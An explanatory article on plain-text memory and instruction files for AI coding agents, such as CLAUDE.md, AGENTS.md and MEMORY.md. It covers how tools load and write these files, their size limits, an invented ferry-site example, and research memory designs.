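# Plain-text memory files: agent memory that people can read and edit

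## What are plain-text memory files, and where did they come from?

A plain-text memory file is an ordinary text file that an AI agent reads in later sessions to recover instructions or facts. An agent here means a program in which a large language model works through a task over many steps, reading files, running commands and using the results to decide what to do next. The best-known memory files include CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and MEMORY.md. They are stored in folders on a user's computer, often next to a software project's code, and anyone with access to the folder can read and edit them in a text editor.

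Most of these files are for coding agents, which write and repair software, so part of the vocabulary comes from programming. The ending ".md" stands for Markdown, a way of formatting text with ordinary characters. A line that begins with # is a heading, and a line that begins with a hyphen is a list item. A repository is a project's folder and the history of its changes, which a program such as Git records. Each saved change in that history is a commit. A diff shows the lines that one version added to or removed from another.

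### Why agents need stored memory

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and ordinary use does not change them. Whatever a user tells an agent goes into the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once. That text is lost at the end of the session, which is one continuous run of the agent. According to Anthropic's documentation, every session of its coding agent, Claude Code, starts with a fresh context window.

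*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a debugging assistant that works on the same code all week. Without memory, it has to rediscover the folder layout every Monday, and it retries the fix that crashed the program on Friday. Users have to repeat themselves too. Anthropic's *Using CLAUDE.md files* describes people explaining the same design decisions and testing requirements at the start of every conversation.

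Context windows have grown from 200,000 tokens (word fragments) in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code, to a million in Claude Fable 5.2, which it added to Claude Code in November 2026. But a window still fills up fast in agent work, and according to Anthropic's *best practices* the model's performance degrades as it fills. Long-running agents make room by summarizing their own history, which tends to drop rare details. Du gives the hypothetical example of an instruction from the first day, such as never to call the production database directly, which might remain after one round of summarizing but be gone by the third. Deployed chatbots and coding assistants have shown similar failures, according to Du. Du also cites a benchmark of linked tasks spread over several sessions, in which agents with an active memory completed over 80% and agents with only a long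 context window about 45%. The benchmark compared having a memory system with having none, so it isn't evidence for text files in particular.

The main alternative to a text file is a vector database. It stores each record with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, so that similar texts have similar numbers. It then finds the records whose embeddings are closest to that of a query. A search for "refund rules" can turn up a note about returning damaged goods, although the two share no words. Du writes that such databases can hold millions of records but lose the relations between them, so one can look up what is most similar to a given record but not what caused it. Text kept in the context window needs no extra machinery and is, in Du's words, "fully transparent" but "ruthlessly capacity-limited". A memory file falls somewhere between a vector database and text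 kept in the window. It can grow far beyond the window on disk, but then something has to select which part the model reads.

### Instructions and notes

Memory files come in two kinds. An instruction file holds directions for work on a project. Agent notes are what the agent writes down for itself as it works. Here is an invented instruction file, ten lines long, for the booking site of a ferry company:

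```
# Harbour: booking site for a ferry company
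## Commands
- Start the site on your own machine: npm run dev
- Run the tests: npm test
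## Rules
- Store every departure time in UTC.
- Never edit files in generated/; a script rewrites them.
- Ask before adding a new outside library.
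## Before finishing
- Run the tests and fix whatever fails.
```

And here are five lines of notes that an agent might have kept while working on the same site:

```
# Notes on Harbour
- Priya is the only developer and likes short summaries.
- Priya turned down a calendar widget: too slow on old phones.
- The spring timetable goes live on 1 April.
- Bug reports are on the "Ferry" board of the issue tracker.
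```

The first file would be useful to any agent or programmer new to the project. It is normally kept in the repository, where the whole team shares it. The second records a particular working relationship. Its line about the calendar widget, for example, could only have been written after Priya had seen one. Its four notes match the four types that Anthropic lists for Claude Code's own notes: facts about the user, feedback on the agent's work, the state of the project, and pointers to information elsewhere. Claude Code stores each note in its own file on the user's machine and uses MEMORY.md as an index. It doesn't save anything that it could work out from the code or that is already in CLAUDE.md.

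Real instruction files look much like the invented one. *On the Use of Agentic Coding Manifests* (Chatlatanagulchai, Thonglek and colleagues, 2025) sorted the contents of 253 CLAUDE.md files from public repositories into 15 categories. Of these files, 77.1% gave directions for building and running the software, 71.9% gave implementation details such as code style, and 64.8% described the system's architecture. Only 8.7% covered security. The typical file had one main heading and five subheadings. The sample comes from the first four months of Claude Code and includes only projects with at least 20 commits after the file appeared, so it describes early users who stayed active.

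The two kinds differ in what the text is for. Who wrote it is a poor guide, because Claude Code will draft a CLAUDE.md when the user types the command /init, and a user can rewrite the agent's notes at any time.

### From README to CLAUDE.md

Programmers have put README files next to their code since the 1970s to tell other people what a program does and how to start it. Configuration files are written for programs, which apply them exactly. If the setting is an indent of two spaces, the editor indents by two spaces. Instruction files are prose, like a README, but the software loads them automatically, like a configuration file. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues class them as configuration files, which fits how they load but overstates how strictly the model follows them. Anthropic calls the text "context, not enforced configuration", and the model sometimes fails to follow it.

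Instruction files first spread among users of AI code editors. Cursor, an editor with a built-in language model, read a file named .cursorrules from a project's top folder, and by 2024 its users were sharing examples. Other tools introduced their own file names. The Zed editor already looked for six names, including .cursorrules, .windsurfrules, .clinerules, .github/copilot-instructions.md and CLAUDE.md, when Leal's *agent*, a mid-2025 change to its source code, added AGENT.md and AGENTS.md.

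CLAUDE.md arrived with Claude Code, which Anthropic announced on 24 February 2025. Anthropic's early documentation listed four first steps for new users, the last two of which were to generate a CLAUDE.md with /init and to have Claude commit it to the repository. Users who followed these steps got a shared document with a public history and a first draft written by the agent. By April, Anthropic's guide to good practice, *Claude Code*, was recommending the file for commands, code style, testing instructions, project quirks and "other information you want Claude to remember". Anthropic required no particular format and asked only that people keep the file concise and readable.

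### AGENTS.md

A team whose members used three different agents had to keep the same instructions in three files with different names. In 2025, the makers of several agents, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Jules, Amp, Cursor and Factory, worked together on a common format, AGENTS.md. Its maintainers describe it as a "README for agents". They kept it separate from the README so that build steps and conventions would not clutter a page meant for people.

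AGENTS.md is a standard Markdown file with no required fields, and a project can use any headings. The maintainers suggest including a project overview, build and test commands, code style, testing instructions and security considerations, plus "anything you'd tell a new teammate". Their shortest sample has two subheadings, one for setup commands and one for code style, with three bullets under each. A large project can put more AGENTS.md files in its subfolders. More than 60,000 open-source projects use the format. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, has looked after it since December 2025.

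Some toolmakers dealt with the competing file names by supporting all of them. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* says that the agent, which works on a repository in the background, accepts AGENTS.md, GitHub's own instruction files, CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md. Claude Code was the last of the well-known agents to support AGENTS.md, even though Anthropic co-founded the foundation. In *Feature Request*, a user named DylanLIiii complained that CLAUDE.md "feels too specific to Claude Code" when other tools were settling on a shared name. In the meantime, people created a CLAUDE.md whose only line imported AGENTS.md, or linked one file name to the other. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic released a version that reads AGENTS.md directly in any project without a CLAUDE.md, and a setting lets users load both.

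Two days later, *I don't want AGENTS.md* (Sarajčić, 2026) argued against the whole idea because agents have different jobs, and a rule that helps one can harm another. An agent that reviews work inherits the builder's assumptions if it gets the builder's instructions, and the builder cannot build if every agent is told to leave files untouched. Sarajčić writes for Kogen, a tool that gives each role its own instructions, and so has an interest in the matter, but the problem is real. It also applies to CLAUDE.md, and extra files in subfolders do not solve it because they divide instructions by folder rather than by role. A few days earlier, Anthropic had added an option to run a helper agent without the user's or the project's CLAUDE.md files.

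Sarajčić's other complaint is that tools can interpret a file differently even when they share a name for it. The documentation supports this, since the tools share a file name and a place to look for it but handle conflicting instructions differently. When two AGENTS.md files conflict, the maintainers of AGENTS.md say the one closest to the edited file should take precedence. Claude Code loads the files from the working folder and the folders above it into the context window together, and Anthropic warns that Claude may pick arbitrarily between contradictory instructions.

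### Notes that agents write for themselves

In early versions of Claude Code, "memory" meant the instruction file. From April 2025, a user could start a message with # to "add to Memory", as Anthropic put it in the release notes. Claude then wrote the remark into a CLAUDE.md file, but the user decided what was worth keeping.

In September 2025 Anthropic gave developers who build their own agents a file-based memory tool. The model can send requests to create, read, edit or delete files in a memory folder, and the developer's own software carries them out and controls where the files are stored. With this tool, the choice of what to record shifted to the model. By April 2026 Claude Code had a similar feature called auto memory, and Anthropic had added a setting for moving its folder. When a user asks Claude Code to remember something, it now saves it in these notes unless the user asks for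 it to go in CLAUDE.md. On 17 September 2026, a day before the AGENTS.md release, the Claude Code extension for the VS Code editor gained separate menu entries called Memory, for the saved notes, and Instructions, for the CLAUDE.md files.

Other tools divide instructions and notes differently. OpenAI's Codex reads instructions from AGENTS.md and has an optional memory feature that writes notes to a folder in the user's home directory. Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that runs in a terminal, looks for GEMINI.md, or for AGENTS.md after a one-line change to its settings. In its 2025 releases, it saved remembered facts to the user's own GEMINI.md, which put instructions and notes in the same file. Cursor and the Copilot coding agent use these files mainly for instructions. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people message through chat apps, relies heavily on both kinds of file. It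 keeps instructions in AGENTS.md, the assistant's character in SOUL.md, lasting facts in MEMORY.md and each day's notes in a dated file.

### Memory files as agent state

Du describes the role of memory with two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

In the first equation, the agent receives an input xₜ, such as a user's message, and the reading step R retrieves content for that input from the agent's memory Mₜ. The model π then chooses an action aₜ based on the input, the retrieved content and its current goals gₜ. In the second equation, an updating step U computes the next state of the memory from the current memory, the input, the action, the feedback oₜ from the environment and any signal of success rₜ. Because memory influences actions and their results are used to update memory, one bad entry can distort the agent's behavior for many steps.

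With memory files, M is text on a disk, so a person with a text editor can change it between steps without going through U. If Priya deletes the line "Ask before adding a new outside library" from the ferry company's file, the agent may now install a library without asking, even with the same weights and the same request. "Agent state" means text outside the model's weights that changes what the agent does next. A line that never reaches the context window, or that the model reads and ignores, has no such effect.

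## How does the text in a file reach the model?

A language model can't read a disk directly, so the agent program around it finds the memory files and copies their text into the context window. The program copies always-loaded text at the start of every session. An on-demand file stays out of the window until the agent opens it or a rule triggers it. The example below follows one line from the ferry company's CLAUDE.md, "Store every departure time in UTC", from the disk to the model in Claude Code.

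### Finding the files

In the starting folder and the folders above it, Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md and also for CLAUDE.local.md, a personal file that Priya keeps out of the shared repository. It also checks two places outside the project. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* lists all of them from the broadest to the most specific, which is the order in which their text enters the window:

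1. The organization's file, which a company installs for everyone on a machine (on Linux, /etc/claude-code/CLAUDE.md).
2. The user's file for all projects, ~/.claude/CLAUDE.md, where ~ stands for the home folder.
3. The project's file, CLAUDE.md or .claude/CLAUDE.md.
4. The user's file for this project, CLAUDE.local.md.

If a project has files at several levels, Claude Code orders them from the top of the disk down to the folder where the session started. At each level, it puts CLAUDE.local.md after CLAUDE.md.

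Claude Code joins all these texts and discards nothing, so if the instruction file in Priya's home folder specifies tabs and the project's file specifies spaces, the model receives both lines. Settings files work differently. When two of them give a value for the same setting, Claude Code uses the one from the closer file, as Anthropic's *Debug your configuration* explains. For the separate rule files described below, an earlier version of Anthropic's documentation gave project rules "higher priority" because they load after the user's own. Anthropic makes no such promise in the current version. The only sure way to get rid of an unwanted line from a higher folder is to keep its file from loading, which the claudeMdExcludes setting can do for any instruction file except the organization's.

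### Imports and conditional rules

A CLAUDE.md file can import other files. Where it contains @docs/git-instructions.md, Claude Code inserts the text of that file. The path is relative to the file that contains the import. An imported file can import others, up to four hops deep. If CLAUDE.md imports A, A imports B, B imports C and C imports D, Claude Code includes the text of D but not of any file that D imports. The user must first approve imports from outside the project.

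Whether Claude Code imports a file depends on how the path is written. It treats a path inside backticks as ordinary text and ignores a path in quotation marks. A space in a path needs a backslash before it. A sentence such as "Read AGENTS.md first" imports nothing, so the file's text reaches Claude only if Claude opens the file.

Imports keep a long file tidy, but they save no room in the window because the imported text loads together with the file that asks for it. To save room, a project can put separate rule files in .claude/rules/ and give each one a header that limits it to certain paths:

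```
---
paths:
  - "web/tickets/**"
---
- Keep prices in whole cents.
```

Claude Code removes the header and loads the rule when Claude reads, writes or edits a file under web/tickets/. A rule without a paths header loads at launch. If Claude Code can't parse the header, it loads the rule in every session, which wastes some space. If the header parses but its only path pattern is invalid, the pattern matches nothing and the rule never loads.

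Claude Code also waits to load a CLAUDE.md in a subfolder of the starting folder until Claude reads, writes or edits another file in that subfolder.

### From file to message

Before passing the text of a CLAUDE.md file to the model, Claude Code removes HTML comments (`<!-- ... -->`) that form their own blocks, except those inside code blocks. Maintainers can use these comments to leave notes for other people without using tokens. Claude still sees the comments if it opens CLAUDE.md as an ordinary file.

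The rest goes to the model as a user message after the system prompt, which holds the toolmaker's standing instructions. The line about UTC therefore reaches the model in the same form as a request that Priya types. To add an instruction to the system prompt instead, a user can pass it with the `--append-system-prompt` option when starting Claude Code.

In the sample session in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, the user's CLAUDE.md takes up 320 tokens, the project's CLAUDE.md 1,800 and the MEMORY.md index 680. The user's first request, to fix a login bug, takes up 45. The figures are illustrative, but they give an idea of how much text the model receives before the user types anything.

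### An example with three files

Suppose the ferry project has grown and now has three instruction files in nested folders:

```
harbour/CLAUDE.md
    <!-- Priya looks after this file. -->
    - Store every departure time in UTC.
    - Run the tests: npm test

harbour/web/CLAUDE.md
    - Run the tests: npm run test:web

harbour/web/tickets/CLAUDE.md
    - Keep prices in whole cents.
```

Priya starts Claude Code in harbour/web/. At launch, the model sees these three lines from the files:

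```
- Store every departure time in UTC.
- Run the tests: npm test
- Run the tests: npm run test:web
```

The text that reaches the model omits the comment. It includes both test commands, with the one from the nearer folder last, but no instruction that the second should replace the first. The third file is below the starting folder, so it isn't loaded yet.

Priya then asks Claude to fix a rounding error, and Claude opens harbour/web/tickets/fares.ts. The window gains the code in that file and one more instruction:

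```
- Keep prices in whole cents.
```

If Claude had added a price calculation to harbour/web/checkout.ts without touching anything in tickets/, it would not have had the rule about cents. A session that starts in harbour/web/tickets/ begins with all four lines, while one that starts in harbour/ begins with only the first two.

### Size limits

Claude Code applies different limits to different kinds of memory file, and what happens past the limit also varies:

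| Kind of file | Limit | What happens past the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The MEMORY.md index | 200 lines or 25 KB, whichever comes first | Claude Code loads the beginning and drops the rest |
| A CLAUDE.md that loads at launch | 4 MiB | Claude Code skips the whole file |
| A subfolder's CLAUDE.md, or a rule limited to certain paths | 40,000 characters with a 200,000-token window; 150,000 with a million-token window (200,000 on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) | Claude receives the beginning and a note telling it to read the rest |

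The files that MEMORY.md lists don't load at launch at all. Claude opens them when it needs them.

Claude Code measures the index each time Claude writes to it. Near the limit, it adds a reminder to shorten the file. Past the limit, it still saves the file but returns an error with an instruction to rewrite it, because the end would not load in the next session. An index with few lines can still be too large. BlitzMetrics' *Why Your Claude Memory File Has A Size Limit*, a marketing company's blog post, describes an index of 133 lines and 61.5 KB that loaded only in part. Claude had not seen one of the user's preferences for more than 17 days. Consolidating the index cut it to 82 lines and 11.8 KB without deleting any memories. This is a single anecdote, but the numbers fit the documented limit.

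The 4 MiB limit does little to protect the window. At roughly four characters per token, a file just under the limit would come to about a million tokens, enough to fill the largest window by itself. Anthropic advises keeping each CLAUDE.md under 200 lines, and Claude Code displays a warning when a file exceeds the recommended length. Magda reports such a warning in *Fixing the 40k CLAUDE.md Warning in a Monorepo*, for a frontend/CLAUDE.md that had grown to 519 lines and 42,500 characters over three months. (A monorepo is one repository that holds many projects.) When a file of that size loads at launch, the model gets all of it. But if someone starts a session in the folder above frontend/, the file loads on demand, and with a 200,000-token window about the last 2,500 characters are now left out unless Claude goes back to read them. Versions of Claude Code before 2.1.309 did not have this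 limit on files that load on demand.

### After a long conversation

When the window is nearly full, Claude Code compacts the conversation by replacing the earlier messages with a summary. It then rereads MEMORY.md, the project's root CLAUDE.md and any rules without path limits from disk, and puts their text back in the window. This brings in any edits Priya has saved to the root CLAUDE.md since launch.

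Files that loaded on demand don't reload right away. Anthropic explains that their text was part of the message history, so it was summarized with everything else. In the ferry example, the exact line about UTC reloads immediately, while the line about cents reloads only when Claude next works with a file in tickets/. If a rule must stay in place, Anthropic advises removing its path limits or moving it to the root CLAUDE.md. An instruction that Priya gave only in conversation isn't in any file, so Claude keeps it only if the summary includes it.

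### How other tools load their files

Codex starts with a global file in the user's home folder, then goes from the project's root down to the folder where the session started. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, the root is by default the folder that contains Git's .git folder. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* describes the rest of the procedure. Codex takes at most one file from each folder, and a file named AGENTS.override.md replaces the AGENTS.md next to it. Codex joins the files in order, and later files override earlier ones because they come later in the prompt. It does this once per run, so the user has to restart Codex for an edit to take effect.

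Codex stops searching at the starting folder. If the ferry project's three files were named AGENTS.md and Priya started Codex in harbour/web/, Codex would automatically load the first two but not the third, even if it later edited fares.ts. The model could still open the third file itself.

Codex limits the files' combined size to 32 KiB by default. Because it adds files from the root down, the general ones can use up the allowance before it reaches the most specific ones, as Vaughan notes in *Advanced AGENTS.md Patterns for Monorepos* (2026). A 30 KiB file at the root leaves 2 KiB for all the folders below it combined. Codex cuts off the excess without warning, according to Vaughan's *The AGENTS.md Bloat Problem* (2026), so many users may be missing instructions without knowing it. OpenAI suggests raising the limit or splitting the text across nested folders. Splitting helps only if some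 of the text moves into folders off the current path, since Codex still counts everything between the root and the starting folder.

Gemini CLI works more like Claude Code. It loads a global GEMINI.md, then the ones in the workspace and the folders above it. Google's *Provide context with GEMINI.md files* also describes a just-in-time step, in which the program looks for GEMINI.md wherever a tool accesses a file or folder, and in the folders above. So it would load the rule about cents when the model opened fares.ts. Gemini CLI sends the combined text with every prompt. A user who edits a file mid-session can type /memory reload to make it scan the folders again.

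Cursor places its rules at the start of the model's context, and each rule's header determines when it is included. According to Cursor's *Rules*, a rule can apply in every chat, when a file matches a pattern, when the model judges it relevant from a short description, or only when the user mentions it by name. With the third option, the model sees the description first and has to request the rest. Cursor merges team, project and user rules in that order, and earlier rules take precedence in a conflict, which is the opposite of how Codex handles it.

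### When a file stays on disk

An agent working in a repository may not have read its AGENTS.md. Large files and subfolders are two reasons, but a small, correctly placed file can also fail to load. By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if there is no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md. A developer who adds a CLAUDE.local.md for personal test data therefore stops Claude from reading the team's AGENTS.md in their own sessions, while everyone else's sessions still load it.

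A change in the software can have the same effect with no change to any file. An earlier version of Cursor's documentation told users that rule files could end in either .md or .mdc. Under the current rules, Cursor ignores a plain .md file in its rules folder. Bugs are another cause. In *["Apply to specific files" Rules do not appear to be applied?]*, 

a thread on Cursor's forum, a user of version 2.5.17 reports that rules with file patterns appeared in the settings but did not seem to apply, although the same rules worked when set to load always.

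The main agent may also have text that its subagents lack. In Claude Code, a subagent handles part of a task in its own context window. The built-in Explore and Plan subagents don't load CLAUDE.md, and a subagent gets the main conversation's MEMORY.md only if it starts as a copy of that conversation.

Text can also reach the model by an unintended route. In *Agents.md isolated within a subdirectory is applied to root?*, another thread on Cursor's forum, a user wanted to know why instructions for one subproject were affecting work elsewhere. Someone had asked the model to search the repository for coding guidelines, and it had found the subproject's AGENTS.md and applied it.

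### Checking what the model received

In Claude Code, `/context all` lists the memory files that loaded at launch. A subfolder's `CLAUDE.md` doesn't appear there, but when it loads, the terminal shows a line with "Loaded" and the file's path. The `/memory` command is mainly for opening and editing files, and its list includes some that don't exist yet, so a `CLAUDE.md` entry there doesn't prove that the file loaded.

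To keep a lasting record of which instruction files load, users can set up a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a certain point. The InstructionsLoaded hook runs whenever a CLAUDE.md or a rule file loads. According to Anthropic, it can record these reasons for loading: the session started, Claude entered a subfolder, a path matched, another file imported this one, or Claude Code reloaded it after compaction. If the file loaded on demand, the record also includes the file that triggered it. The hook does not run when Claude Code reads an AGENTS.md directly, so that file's absence from the log doesn't mean it failed to load.

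A list of loaded files doesn't show how much of each file's text reached the model. Gemini CLI shows the number of loaded files at the bottom of the screen, and its `/memory show` command prints their full combined text. Users can check Codex's log for the files it loaded, and the tutorial site Simplified Guide demonstrates a command, `codex debug prompt-input`, that prints the instructions as the model receives them. Users can search that output for the last line of the most specific file to see whether the 32 KiB limit cut it off.

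OpenAI also suggests asking Codex to summarize its current instructions. This is quick, but an agent that can search a disk may open the file to answer, in which case the question itself caused the text to enter the context window. Anthropic's advice for testing a new subfolder CLAUDE.md avoids a similar problem. The user creates the file instead of asking Claude to write it, then has Claude read another file in that folder and watches for the "Loaded" line. That line confirms only that the text reached the model, not that the model follows it.

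## How does an agent write notes for itself?

When an agent keeps notes, the language model carries out most of the updating step, which Du calls U. It selects what to keep, chooses a file and writes the text. Claude Code, the best-documented case, writes its notes during the session, while the user is still working.

### The write cycle in Claude Code

The cycle begins when Claude comes across something that could be useful in a later session. Priya might correct Claude, mention a deadline or ask it to remember something. Anthropic says that Claude judges whether the information "would be useful in a future conversation", and not every session produces a note.

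Claude writes four kinds of notes. User notes cover a person's role, expertise and working preferences. Feedback notes record both corrections and approaches the user has confirmed, so "yes, keep doing it that way" can lead to a note. Project notes cover ongoing work, deadlines and decisions, and reference notes point to places such as a dashboard.

The rule against saving what Claude could find again in the code covers architecture, file paths and debugging fixes. A fix that worked is already in the code, so a note would duplicate it and could go out of date. But failed fixes often leave no trace in the code, and Anthropic's list doesn't mention them. Du's debugging assistant, which retries a fix that has already crashed the program, needs a note of that failure.

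Claude then saves the memory in a separate topic file, with a name such as user_role.md or feedback_testing.md. A header gives the type of note, and Claude Code adds the time Claude last wrote the file. This time helps Claude and the user judge how current the note is, but an old fact gets a new date if Claude merely rewords it.

When a topic file on the subject already exists, Claude has to choose between editing it and starting another. Gallego (2026), in *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool*, built this choice into a system for writing tasks. The model first turns a specific criticism into a general rule. For example, it turns a complaint that paragraph 2 lacked synesthetic language into a principle about blending the senses. It then creates a file or edits an old one, which gives it a chance to merge duplicates and resolve contradictions. Gallego prompts the model to use general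 file names, such as research_notes.txt instead of research_notes_for_task_123.txt, because it later has to pick files by their names. After 12 tasks of mixed types, the agent had eight files.

Next, Claude updates MEMORY.md, Claude Code's index file. When the index gets close to its size limit, Claude Code's reminder suggests shortening it by giving each memory a single line, putting the details in topic files, and combining or removing outdated entries. If the index goes over the limit, Claude gets an error, but the save isn't undone, so the index on disk stays complete until Claude rewrites it.

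A later session starts with only the index, so Claude may not open a useful note if its line in the index is vague. The interface shows the user messages such as "Saved 2 memories" and "Recalled 2 memories" when Claude writes or reads notes.

### An example: from npm to pnpm

Suppose that Priya's ferry site switches from npm to pnpm. Both are programs that install the outside libraries a JavaScript project uses, and both keep a lock file that lists the exact version of each library. Claude already has a note about installing, from a correction in March. These invented files show the notes before the switch:

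```
MEMORY.md
    - [Priya](user_priya.md): only developer, likes short summaries
    - [Installing packages](feedback_packages.md): npm ci, not npm install

feedback_packages.md
    ---
    type: feedback
    modified: 2026-03-02T10:15:00Z
    ---
    Install packages with npm ci, not npm install.
    Why: npm install changed the lock file and broke a release.
```

Priya types, "Remember that we've moved from npm to pnpm." If the cycle goes well, the files now look like this:

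```
MEMORY.md
    - [Priya](user_priya.md): only developer, likes short summaries
    - [Installing packages](feedback_packages.md): pnpm, not npm

feedback_packages.md
    ---
    type: feedback
    modified: 2026-12-04T09:30:00Z
    ---
    Use pnpm, not npm. The project moved on 4 December 2026.
    Install packages with pnpm install --frozen-lockfile.
    Why: an install that changed the lock file once broke a release.
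```

Claude edited the old note and kept its reason, which also applies to pnpm. If it had created a second topic file, the index would list both "npm ci" and "pnpm", and the next session would start with two conflicting lines.

There is still a conflict with the project's CLAUDE.md, which gives the commands `npm run dev` and `npm test`. Priya's request changed only the notes, so those two lines stay as they are until Priya edits them or asks Claude to. The notes also stay on one machine. A session on Priya's second laptop would have the old CLAUDE.md and no note about pnpm. The complete change therefore includes two lines in the shared file:

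```
- Start the site on your own machine: pnpm dev
- Run the tests: pnpm test
```

If Priya had only mentioned the switch in passing, Claude might have saved nothing, because it can recognize a pnpm project by its lock file. But Anthropic gives "always use pnpm, not npm" as an example of something Claude saves when a user asks. A direct request probably outweighs the rule about skipping what is in the code, though Anthropic doesn't say so explicitly.

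### The memory tool's file operations

Claude Code edits its notes with the same tools that it uses on code. For developers who build their own agents, Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a separate set of six commands, which the developer's software carries out. The recommended behavior is as follows:

| Command | What it does | When it returns an error |
|---|---|---|
| view | Lists a folder two levels deep, or shows a file with line numbers | The path doesn't exist |
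| create | Writes a new file | The file already exists |
| str_replace | Replaces a passage, or deletes it if Claude gives no replacement | The passage is missing or occurs more than once |
| insert | Adds text after a given line | The line number is outside the file |
| delete | Removes a file, or a folder and everything in it | The path doesn't exist |
| rename | Renames or moves a file or folder | The new name is already in use |

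The str_replace command requires the old text to match exactly and to occur only once in the file, which prevents edits in the wrong place. In the March version of Priya's note, "npm install" occurs twice. A request to replace it would change nothing and return both line numbers, so Claude would have to try again with a longer passage.

The create command offers less protection. In the description Claude reads, the command "creates or overwrites" a file, but the recommended behavior is to refuse if the file exists. Anthropic accepts either behavior. In an application that overwrites, Claude can erase an old note by reusing its name.

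The memory folder's path, /memories, is a prefix that the developer's software can map to files on a disk, keys in a database or encrypted storage. Claude works with what look like text files in every case, but a person can open them in an editor only if the developer has stored them as text files.

When the memory tool is on, Anthropic automatically adds a system prompt instruction for Claude to view the memory folder before doing anything else and to record its progress, on the assumption that the context window could be reset at any moment. Anthropic also suggests a routine for software projects that run over many sessions. The first session creates a progress log, a checklist of features and a pointer to any startup script. Each later session reads these files first and updates the log before it ends.

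### Memory in Claude Managed Agents

In Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents on managed infrastructure, an agent reads and writes memory with its ordinary file tools rather than special memory commands. A developer can attach up to eight memory stores to a session, and each appears as a folder under /mnt/memory/. The system prompt includes a note describing what each folder contains. The memory feature entered public beta on 23 April 2026, according to the guide *Claude Managed Agents*.

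Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says agents use memory most effectively when it builds on tools they already have. It adds that the company's latest models save better-organized notes this way and choose more carefully what to remember. The announcement mentions internal benchmarks but gives no scores, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the files and how much from the models.

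According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, each memory can hold up to 100 kB, or about 25,000 tokens, and each store can hold up to 2,000 memories. Anthropic recommends many small files. When a store is full, the agent can still edit old memories but can't create new ones. Anthropic keeps a version of every change and records which session made it. A developer can also attach a store as read-only so that the file system rejects every write, which an instruction such as "don't change these notes" can't guarantee.

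### When Codex and OpenClaw write

Codex writes most of its notes after the session. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, the memory feature was off by default at launch and unavailable in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland.

After a session has been idle for a set time (six hours by default), Codex extracts possible memories from the conversation, removes secrets and saves the results in a local database. A separate agent then merges some of these candidates, drops others, and writes the result to text files in ~/.codex/memories/. The storage is therefore a mix of local files and database records (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex Built-In Memory Deep Dive*). OpenAI's *Chronicle*, about a feature that makes memories from screen captures, confirms that the finished memories are unencrypted Markdown.

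The delay lets Codex judge from the whole conversation, including whether an early idea turned out to work. But a correction Priya makes at ten in the morning may not reach a session she starts at noon. *Codex CLI Memory Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a command that avoids the wait. Typing `/m_update this project uses pnpm, not npm` saves the fact at once, and Codex has it from the next session on. In the second phase, Codex also considers how often it has used each memory, so frequently used notes last longer than unused ones. OpenAI still advises teams to use AGENTS.md or the project's documentation for any rule that must always apply.

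OpenClaw takes notes as it works and sorts them by how long they should last. Its documentation assigns lasting facts, decisions and preferences to MEMORY.md, which lin-guanguo's *OpenClaw Memory System Research* describes as the curated long-term store. The assistant only appends to the dated daily file. Priya's switch to pnpm belongs in MEMORY.md, while a failed install that afternoon belongs in the daily file.

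OpenClaw also gives the model an extra turn to save notes before it compacts a long conversation. The user normally doesn't see this turn, which includes a prompt to write down anything lasting. The default wording in ClawHub's *OpenClaw Memory* begins, "Session nearing compaction. Store durable memories now." The model can answer that it has nothing to store. The extra turn can prevent the loss of a correction that was in the conversation but not yet in a file, provided the model recognizes that the correction matters.

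### Keeping the original record: SOMEM

In all of these systems, the model may rewrite a note until nobody can tell what the user originally said. Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?*, deal with this by separating the evidence from the notes. Their system, SOMEM, has three layers of text. Source records contain the original interactions, and the agent can't change them. Topic files are the agent's own notes, which it can rewrite, split and regroup as it likes. Core is a small file of lasting preferences and requirements that loads with every question. Two equations describe an update:

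Sₜ = Append(Sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

(Tₜ, Cₜ) = Organize(Sₜ, Tₜ₋₁, Cₜ₋₁)

The first step appends the new interactions xₜ to the Source records S. In the second step, the model uses those records and its existing notes to write new Topic files T and a new Core C. Appending is mechanical, so a bad decision in the second step can't damage the records.

Every statement in a Topic file has a footnote with a date and a link to its source. Here is the pnpm example in that format:

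```
# Harbour
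## Package manager

Used npm at first.[^e1] Moved to pnpm in December.[^e2]
^5d20c7aa

[^e1]: Time: 2026-03-02; Sources: D1:4
[^e2]: Time: 2026-12-04; Sources: D2:1
```

The code under the paragraph is a fixed identifier that other files can link to. Unlike the Claude Code note above, this note keeps the old fact beside the new one and dates both, so an agent could answer a question about what the project used in the spring.

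Before SOMEM saves the model's edits, a program checks that the Source records are unchanged, no links are broken and the dates are valid. If a check fails, SOMEM keeps the previous version. After a successful edit, the program builds a timeline, a map of links and a list of recent notes from the Topic files, so the model doesn't have to update the same fact in four places. SOMEM can also test the notes with a factual question about the new interaction and have the model repair them if they don't contain the answer.

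Fu and colleagues found that the original records mattered more than the notes when a model answered a set of questions about long conversations. They withheld one layer at a time from the model, and accuracy fell further without the Source records than without the Topic files. They withheld the layers only after the notes were complete, so the test doesn't show how an agent would write notes if it had no sources to fall back on.

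### A place for each kind of note: PraxisMem

SOMEM lets the model decide how to group its notes. PraxisMem, which Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memorizing Who, Knowing How*, designed for personal assistants, gives each kind of note a fixed place:

| Location | Contents | In the pnpm example |
|---|---|---|
| USER.md | The user's current preferences and constraints | Priya uses pnpm |
| MEMORY.md | An index that links current facts to dated events | Package manager: see the December events |
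| events/*.md | Dated changes | 4 December: moved from npm to pnpm |
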